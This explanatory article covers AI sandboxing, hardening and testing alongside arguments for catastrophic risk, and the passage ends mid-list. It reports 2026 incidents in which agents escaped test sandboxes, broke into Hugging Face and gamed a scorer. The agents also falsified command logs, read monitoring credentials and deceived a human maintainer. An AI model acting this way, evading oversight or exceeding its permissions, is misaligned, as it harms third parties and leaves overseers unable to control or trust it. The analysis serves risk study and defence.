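# Near-Term AI Security Measures and Catastrophic AI Risk

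## The measures, the arguments and the terms

Near-term AI security measures are steps that developers and governments are taking now to prevent harm from advanced AI systems and from people who attack or abuse them. The main ones are sandboxing, security hardening and pre-deployment testing. Many researchers argue that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity. People disagree about how much of that argument would still hold if every developer had excellent sandboxes, security and testing. Some think almost none of it would, while others think the main danger would be unchanged. Still others value these measures as protection against both ordinary attackers and an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

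The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can delete a file or send a payment itself, whereas a chatbot's errors affect the world through a person who acts on them.

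### Three measures

Sandboxing means running an AI system in a restricted computing environment so that its actions cannot affect anything outside it. A developer might give an agent a simulated computer with copies of a few files and no internet connection. This protects the developer's network and the outside world whether a harmful action results from a programming error, a malicious instruction that a stranger hid in a document, or a goal that the agent picked up in training. The protection fails if the agent finds a flaw in the environment that lets it out. It also depends on what passes through the channels that operators leave open on purpose, which every useful system needs. For example, a sandboxed model can still write a dangerous answer, and a person can carry that answer outside.

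Security hardening means making a developer's systems harder to break into or out of, by patching flaws, restricting permissions, blocking outbound traffic and protecting model weights. Preventing break-ins requires different defences from preventing breakouts.

Security against theft protects the weights from criminals, foreign spies, and employees who work for them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), once somebody holds an unauthorised copy, the developer no longer has any control over the model, and the holder can remove its safety training by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the number of people who can access the weights on their own authority, and building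 interfaces that let engineers do their usual work without direct access. These measures help only while the dangerous ability is hard to find elsewhere, because an adversary can otherwise use the system of a less careful developer.

Containment protects everything else from the model, which runs inside the developer's defences and has genuine credentials. Shah and colleagues treat the model like an untrusted employee, with access control, detection of unusual behaviour, and logs for auditors to check. They argue that AI systems will probably do more specialised work than human staff, so developers can grant them narrower permissions. The defenders must still know which permissions are harmless and notice abuse in time. Some containment measures also protect against theft. Blocking outbound traffic, for example, hinders both a thief copying weights and an agent trying to reach the internet.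 But vetting employees does not stop an agent from finding its own way out of a test environment, as some did in 2026.

Pre-deployment testing means measuring what a model can do, and what it tends to do, before its release. It protects the public by informing the developer's decision to release the model, add safeguards or hold back, but blocks nothing by itself. For dangerous abilities, Shah and colleagues describe a procedure in which experts work out how an attacker could cause severe harm, build proxy tasks for the skills involved, and set a score at which the developer must add protections. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a low score supports the simplest kind. After a high score, a red team tries to defeat the protections as an attacker would. The developer gives the team advantages, such as full knowledge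 of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort.

Test results mean little unless the testers draw out everything the model can do and its behavior in the test predicts its behavior afterwards. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens both conditions because the model may perform below its ability or behave better than it would outside the test. A test before release also comes too late to prevent any harm the model does while the developer is using it internally.

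Containment covers all the limits people place on an AI system from outside, including sandboxing, permissions and monitoring; some authors call this control. Developers usually combine several safeguards in the hope that one stops what another lets through, an approach called defence in depth. Three safeguards that each miss one attempt in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if the same weakness causes all their failures.

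### Three arguments for catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure, up to and including extinction. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A cyberattack that shut down power grids across a continent would be catastrophic but not existential, because people could recover from it.

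Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies a similar scale to loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. "Deviation" is harm below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, though containing it may take great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control means extinction. The scale does not clearly cover an outcome in which humanity survives but has no power over its future. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) count that outcome as existential in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss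 of Control*.

Three separate arguments lead to a catastrophe, and a measure can defeat one of them and leave another standing.

**Misuse** is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. The argument from misuse holds even if every AI system obeys its user perfectly.

1. AI systems can give, or soon will give, substantial help with attacks that could kill many people or disable critical infrastructure.
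2. Some people want to carry out such attacks, and lack of skill is part of what stops them.
3. Some of these people will get the help, by evading a model's safeguards, by stealing its weights or by turning to a careless developer.
4. Society's defences will not improve fast enough to cancel out the help.
5. Therefore people could use AI to cause a catastrophe.

Capability tests examine premise 1, and hardening systems against theft closes one of the routes in premise 3. Better alignment does not necessarily weaken the argument. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a system that is controllable enough to follow human instructions but not robust enough to refuse the wrong ones. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them from outside, but this also lets those people repurpose them.

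**Loss of control of systems near today's level.** Apollo's analysis supplies most of the steps here.

1. Economic and strategic pressure leads people to give agents broader permissions and to use them where mistakes are costly, as in power grids, armed forces and AI research itself.
2. Agents sometimes act against their operators' intentions, either because training gave them the wrong aims or because they malfunction.
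3. Where many systems depend on one another, some of the resulting failures will spread before operators can stop them.
4. Therefore an AI system not much more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe.

The most likely result is a limited disaster, and ordinary engineering can address every premise. Operators can refuse the permissions in premise 1, tests can expose some of the behaviour in premise 2, and a sandbox can interrupt the spread in premise 3. Apollo Research therefore recommends starting with an agent's deployment setting, tools and permissions, because people can decide these today even though the model's capabilities are highly uncertain. However, these measures can miss what Barrett and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight, because it can happen even when every sandbox works. They distinguish it from active loss of control,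 in which an AI system undermines oversight.

**Loss of control of systems far more capable than people.** *The Problem* is among the bluntest statements of this argument. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has worked on the question for two decades.

1. AI progress does not stop at human level, and developers who continue will build artificial superintelligence: AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.
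2. A superintelligence will pursue long-term goals persistently, because success at long and difficult tasks requires it.
3. Present methods of training cannot reliably give it the goals that its developers intend.
4. Power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals will try to secure them and to prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down.
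5. People could not stop a system so much more capable than themselves.
6. Therefore the expected result of building one is human extinction.

"Goal" here does not imply feelings. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it and keeps playing to win. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), three philosophers writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this line of thought as "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and treat it as conditional on certain assumptions. They consider separately whether AI systems might seek power, whether they might obtain it, and whether that could lead to catastrophe. MIRI's research leadership is much more confident and puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. This figure is a judgement and is not based on measured frequencies.

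Sandboxing and hardening are relevant to premise 5. Testing would be relevant to premise 3 if a test could reveal a system's goals. The remaining premises would be true even if security were excellent, so the argument depends on whether external limits can contain the kind of system it describes.

The boundary between the two loss-of-control arguments depends on how AI capability grows. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave novel risks from superintelligence to later work. They can postpone those risks because they expect no large, sudden jumps in general capability, so developers would have a chance to find flaws in their safeguards along the way. MIRI expects many of the relevant problems to stay hidden in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt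 that matters.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the focus on escape is a mistake. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence will confer, together with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. If he is right, much of the danger would remain even if a superintelligence never left its sandbox, because people could still use what it discovered.

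### Alignment and containment

Alignment means shaping an AI system so that it does what its developers and users intend. Containment restricts the system from outside without trying to change its aims. The contrast goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which compared a developer to an employer who wants an employee to carry out his wishes. Bostrom divided the possible solutions into motivation selection, which influences what an AI system wants to do, and capability control, which restricts what it can do (summarised in the EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Motivation selection method*).

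*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the main kinds of capability control:

- boxing, which keeps contact between the AI and the outside world to a minimum;
- incentive methods, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals;
- stunting, which limits its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a set line.

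Motivation selection includes writing down the desired goals or rules, giving the system modest aims, having it work out what people would want on reflection, and enhancing a mind that already has acceptable motives.

Sandboxing is a newer name for boxing. Pre-deployment tests resemble tripwires, and Bostrom's condition that the system must not know about the test is an early form of the worry about evaluation awareness. Capability control is broader than containment because it also includes stunting, which can change the system itself. None of the three measures selects the system's motives, although test results can guide training meant to do so.

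Bostrom held that either family of methods must be in place before an AI system becomes superintelligent. An essay on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that afterwards the system could have a decisive strategic advantage, and people might be unable to constrain it at all. The reading-group guide adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to help only temporarily, because somebody less careful may build an unconstrained system. The guide also raises the possibility that this is too pessimistic, since a constrained system might do nearly as much useful work as an aligned one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

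Developers can combine the families. Shah and colleagues first try to train an aligned model, then add monitoring and access control in case the training has failed.

### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In its example, Alice sends Bob a message over a line where noise may garble it. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to detect errors. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the text on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

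Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, look at who needs protection. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. The two fields also reason differently. Let *L*(θ, *x*) stand for the harm that a system with settings θ does when it receives input *x*. Safety engineers typically choose θ to make the average harm small over the inputs they expect:

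min over θ of E[*L*(θ, *x*)], with *x* drawn from the expected inputs.

Security engineers assume that an adversary picks the input, and try to make the worst case small:

min over θ of max over *x* of *L*(θ, *x*), with *x* any input open to the adversary.

If a failure occurs by chance once in a million uses, an attacker who controls what triggers it may be able to cause it every time. One successful attack can therefore discredit a defence that works well on average.

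This difference explains a dispute over jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. Critics point out that the bomb-making instructions people extract this way are naive and impractical. On the security view, the broken guardrail is still a failure, and studying it now prepares developers for models whose answers would be dangerous. The labels also affect funding and diplomacy. The US National Science Foundation excluded defence against adversaries from a grant programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such defence under another programme. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security, so parties to an agreement on "AI safety" could interpret its scope differently.

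Classifying accidents as safety problems and attacks as security problems works well for a self-driving car that misreads a wet road or a hacker who takes over its brakes, but less well for a misaligned agent. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives, and the existential threats that might follow from them, under safety because nobody intended the harm. Yet an agent that searches for a gap in its sandbox is acting as an adversary. Even though training produced this behaviour by accident, the defence against it has to consider the worst case. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial reasoning has been entering safety work, particularly on existential risk. Shah and colleagues sort risks by which party is the adversary: the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment. They also expect mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its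 weights.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only afterwards. The survey argues that taxonomies of attack types systematically misclassify this threat because it has no external adversary. It also says that no test before deployment can detect the threat, which is true by definition. Experiments would have to show how many real models fit the definition and whether they would pass every test that people can devise.

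### The measures against the arguments

The table is a first assessment. It takes each argument's premises as stated and assumes that each measure works about as well as its designers could hope. "Directly" means the measure blocks or checks a premise, "partly" means it weakens a premise or gains time, and "not at all" means it leaves every premise intact. Hardening has two rows because it serves two purposes, with different results.

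| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control near today's level | Loss of control far above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Partly: limits what a hostile user's agent can reach, but harmful answers still get out | Directly: keeps harmful actions from spreading | Partly: may delay an escape |
| Hardening to keep thieves out | Directly: denies attackers the weights | Not at all: the operator's own agent causes the harm | Not at all: the developer's own copy is dangerous enough |
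| Hardening to keep a model in | Partly: narrow permissions also restrict a hostile user's agent | Directly: limits and exposes unwanted actions | Partly: holds only while people can foresee the ways out |
| Pre-deployment testing | Directly: measures the dangerous abilities | Partly: measures ability better than future conduct | Partly: may warn that the level is near, but cannot confirm the system's goals |

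## How AI agents left their test environments in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against outside computers and people during tests of their hacking ability at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, Anthropic's cases arose in misconfigured tests, and AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

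### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

The largest case involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI explains that it switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service that many agents shared.

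The first signs came during training in May. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not access, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw one of them using the board and going online without permission.

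On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Heavy activity continued until the service failed on 4 July, and responders discovered the administrator-level break-in only after that failure. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

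By 8 July, agents had got online again through a different, previously unknown flaw. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from the first of those processes to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

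Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know whose. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Staff reconstructed about 17,600 events with help from GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model run on their own hardware. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the guardrails of other providers' models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

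OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. The alert that exposed OpenAI's agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. It concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the test runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July investigators found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

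Security failed for both technical and human reasons. The sandbox relied on a shared service that agents could attack, and closing one flaw left others open. Monitoring tools raised alarms, but OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

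### What the agents were trying to do

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside evidence on the agents' aims. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works).

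OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those later took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cyber filters off. In its first statement, OpenAI described the internal model, the stronger of the two, as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August the company was calling it a prototype it had never intended to release.

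OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on a different aim, learning how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives were often hard to tell apart, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely. On both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

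Many of the tasks were impossible or nearly so. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that serve as proof of success. They did not submit the codes because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

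The instructions said an agent must use only the flaw named in its task, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally acted on their scruples. One declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

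Agents also falsified the record of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts. In the known cases, they were running small trials of a technique for deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, but warn that their searches could have missed clearer signs.

OpenAI attributes part of this behaviour to training, which sometimes rewarded agents for reaching the right answer in an unintended way and so made similar behaviour more likely later. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits more and more often.

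### What METR could not examine

METR's agreement with OpenAI confined the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the episodes in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It also excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the intruders got;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
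- whether it belonged to a wider pattern of incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

As a result, outsiders have checked the account of what the agents did and reasoned, but they rely largely on OpenAI's own account of why its security failed. The company says it had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

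The researchers name two further weaknesses. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, which influenced some drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They also had far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose.

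### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anadolu Agency reported the details in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

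The security failure began with the test set-up, which let the agents reach real organisations. Anthropic's reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake on 27 June, when they understood where an alert came from but let the run continue.

Less is known about the aims of Anthropic's agents than about OpenAI's, because no outside group has published a comparable study of their reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR says Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documents dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

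### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. Its staff ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In 10 attempts, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

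AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Readers cannot conclude from these figures that one model is more dangerous than the other without knowing how many of the 122 runs each made. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the technical paper on his blog, including AISI's statement that the attempts were unsuccessful and, to the best of its knowledge, caused no real-world harm.

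To complete the challenge, the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). The known deception in OpenAI's case was aimed mostly at an automatic scorer, whereas these agents tried to deceive a person. AISI described "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and said it had not anticipated such severity.

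Containment failed more simply than at OpenAI, because AISI had provided the internet connection and had not told the agents what not to do online. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists both as possible contributing factors, along with the disabled safeguards. Monitoring worked comparatively well. Staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's systems on 28 July and, according to Cyber Daily, began investigating within an hour, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

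Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said its own incident was separate from AISI's and from another involving the security company Irregular. Some commentators suspected that the developers' disclosures were a publicity stunt.

### Changes after the incidents

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and soon removed the package service from the affected research environment. It moved the work done there into stronger sandboxes, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. In its technical report, OpenAI sets out a longer-term plan to put high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent escape. OpenAI is also preparing AI agents to attack its defences continually and find gaps before they are exploited.

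OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of chains of thought, which had mainly covered its staff's use of coding agents, to training runs and tests. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule would have called for a pause after the alert of 27 June, because that alarm was genuine.

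OpenAI is also adding training examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties, penalising more kinds of cheating, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the instructions and software used in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, designed after it learned how the incident unfolded, and METR did not check them. Some of the measures were unfinished in August, including a tool for halting tests across the company.

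Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. AISI ended the tests and quarantined the environments where they ran. Anthropic said in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers study the most serious ones, looking for the motives behind the behaviour and how those motives arose in training.

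## The view that this is ordinary security and that extinction talk distracts from it

Many security specialists, and some critics of the AI industry, think the incidents of 2026 were ordinary security failures. They believe that engineers already know how to keep an agent away from computers it should not access, and that talk of human extinction draws effort away from that work. Most of them still expect serious damage from AI, caused mainly by criminals, hostile states and careless operators.

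### Who holds the view

Derek Banks and Eric Capuano work for Black Hills Information Security, a company that tests and defends other organisations' networks. Banks told SC Media in September 2026 that nobody had yet seen AI agents invent a new class of attack. The models learned from published security research and attack code, so he does not regard them as "a source of some alien capability". He thinks they have changed the speed and scale of attacks. Capuano, who runs the company's intrusion monitoring, told Global Security Mag that his profession had seen the OpenAI failure many times before, with human contractors and misconfigured accounts.

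Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the language people use about the incidents and to predictions that nobody could prove false.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, refers in its title to a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI. They have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from what they consider apocalyptic exaggeration, and they want people to examine AI the same way.

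*AI's risks are no reason for panic* (October 2026), a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in The Korea Times, is milder. It calls for "prudence more than panic" and notes that experts have reached no consensus on extinction. It still calls on Congress to fund alignment research and government testing of high-risk models.

Zack Korman, a security engineer, runs a startup that uses AI to monitor AI agents. He worried about extinction in 2016, when he was reading Bostrom at Oxford. He now thinks the worry is dangerous, and titled one of his posts "This focus on AI causing human extinction is going to get people killed."

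### Known safeguards and the 2026 incidents

Capuano blames the OpenAI incident on too much access, too little limitation of the task, and a lack of anyone watching the logs as events happened. "The fixes aren't new," he says, and companies can apply them without waiting for legislation:

- Each agent gets its own identity and the narrowest permissions that let it do its job.
- Agents run on a separate part of the network, which blocks every outgoing connection that nobody has specifically approved.
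- The system records each action an agent takes, and sends the records to the staff who already watch for intrusions.
- A person approves anything that deletes data, moves money or changes a live system, until the agent has a long enough record to justify dropping the step.
- A named person is responsible for the emergency stop and has tested it.

Denis Calderone, of the security company Suzu Labs, also recommends keeping monitoring tools on a separate network that agents can't see, because an agent that can see which actions raise alarms may learn to avoid them. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own monitoring tool on 19 July.

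Some people who take the larger danger seriously accept much of this diagnosis. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security at Meta, said on the podcast behind ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such a breakout could happen and did not take basic precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, although they do not think control is solved.

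This view fits some incidents better than others. Blocking outgoing traffic would probably have prevented the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, where the test set-up left real organisations within reach. OpenAI, however, had already cut off direct internet access, and its agents got out through a shared service, using a flaw that nobody could patch because it was not yet known. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* treats these as different classes of failure for that reason. A second barrier behind the shared service might still have stopped the agents, and OpenAI now plans to build one.

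OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and then let the run continue, so Capuano's point about unwatched logs does not quite match the record either. Narrower permissions would not have corrected that error of judgement.

OpenAI's agents set up their own message board. Banks dismisses the idea of agents doing this because his teams do not see it in their work with clients. His experience is good evidence about criminals who use AI, but it is little evidence about what happens inside a laboratory that runs thousands of experimental agents at once.

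Security practitioners also disagree among themselves. Dana Simberkoff, chief risk officer of the software company AvePoint, told SC Media that the industry is advancing faster than its ability to understand or control what it builds. Diana Kelley of Noma Security thinks an AI takeover of the entire internet is "a huge leap", but finds it credible that poorly controlled agents could run large networks of hijacked computers. Ryan McCurdy of the database company Liquibase points out that one remedy, having a human check every decision, would defeat much of the purpose of using agents.

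### The word "rogue" and the developer's responsibility

In a post on X that Common Dreams reported in July, Khlaaf complained that terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to groupthink. She wrote that people who use them cannot tell autonomy from a faulty reward function "on a task it was directed and given access to do". A reward function is the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. People at OpenAI chose the scoring rule, the task and the tools, and switched off the filters. Calling the result a rogue agent suggests that it had an independent will and makes the company look like a victim of its own product.

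Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed AI for more than 40 years, similarly criticizes press accounts in which agents escape from cages and scheme as a swarm. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes her as saying that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions."

Calling an agent a defective product has legal consequences, because it implies that its maker should pay for the damage, as with a car whose brakes fail. Ted Miracco, who heads the security company Approov, told Global Security Mag that simple product liability would be the most effective safeguard. Bloomberg has called on Congress to clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders.

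The Breakthrough Journal writers explain the agents' conduct without reference to will or consciousness. In their view, training had rewarded cheating and concealment, and the agents repeated that behavior when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox. The writers also call the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an order not to hack a website, and because nobody can agree on a single human will for a model to be aligned with.

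Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, drew the opposite lesson from the incident. He wrote on X that no malicious person was using OpenAI's model to do harm and that "the AI itself was the attacker." He and Khlaaf largely agree about the mechanism. Attributing the behaviour to faulty rewards does not make it less dangerous, since many alignment researchers worry about faulty rewards because they can produce behaviour nobody wanted. A developer can be fully responsible for an agent even when the agent disregards its instructions.

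Khlaaf's phrase "given access to do" describes the AISI tests better than it describes OpenAI's, where agents broke an instruction that many of them had understood. OpenAI's tests also weaken the charge of incoherence, because anyone can check whether an agent obeyed an explicit rule, even if philosophers never agree on what humanity wants.

### Specific pathways to extinction

Khlaaf demands evidence for the extinction forecasts themselves. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. One way to make such a forecast testable is to ask how an AI system would kill everyone and examine each method separately.

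A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

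The researchers found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause human extinction. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI system launched all of them at the places that would burn most, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Enormous numbers of people would die, but some would survive and could rebuild the population.

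Vermeer's team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but about one in 1.7 million of the world's 8.3 billion people. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality. The attacker would then need to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while the people who maintain power stations and data centres were also dying. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

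Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some regions habitable, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the plastic people produce in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but was unsure what part AI would play.

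Across the scenarios, they concluded that an AI system would need all of four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
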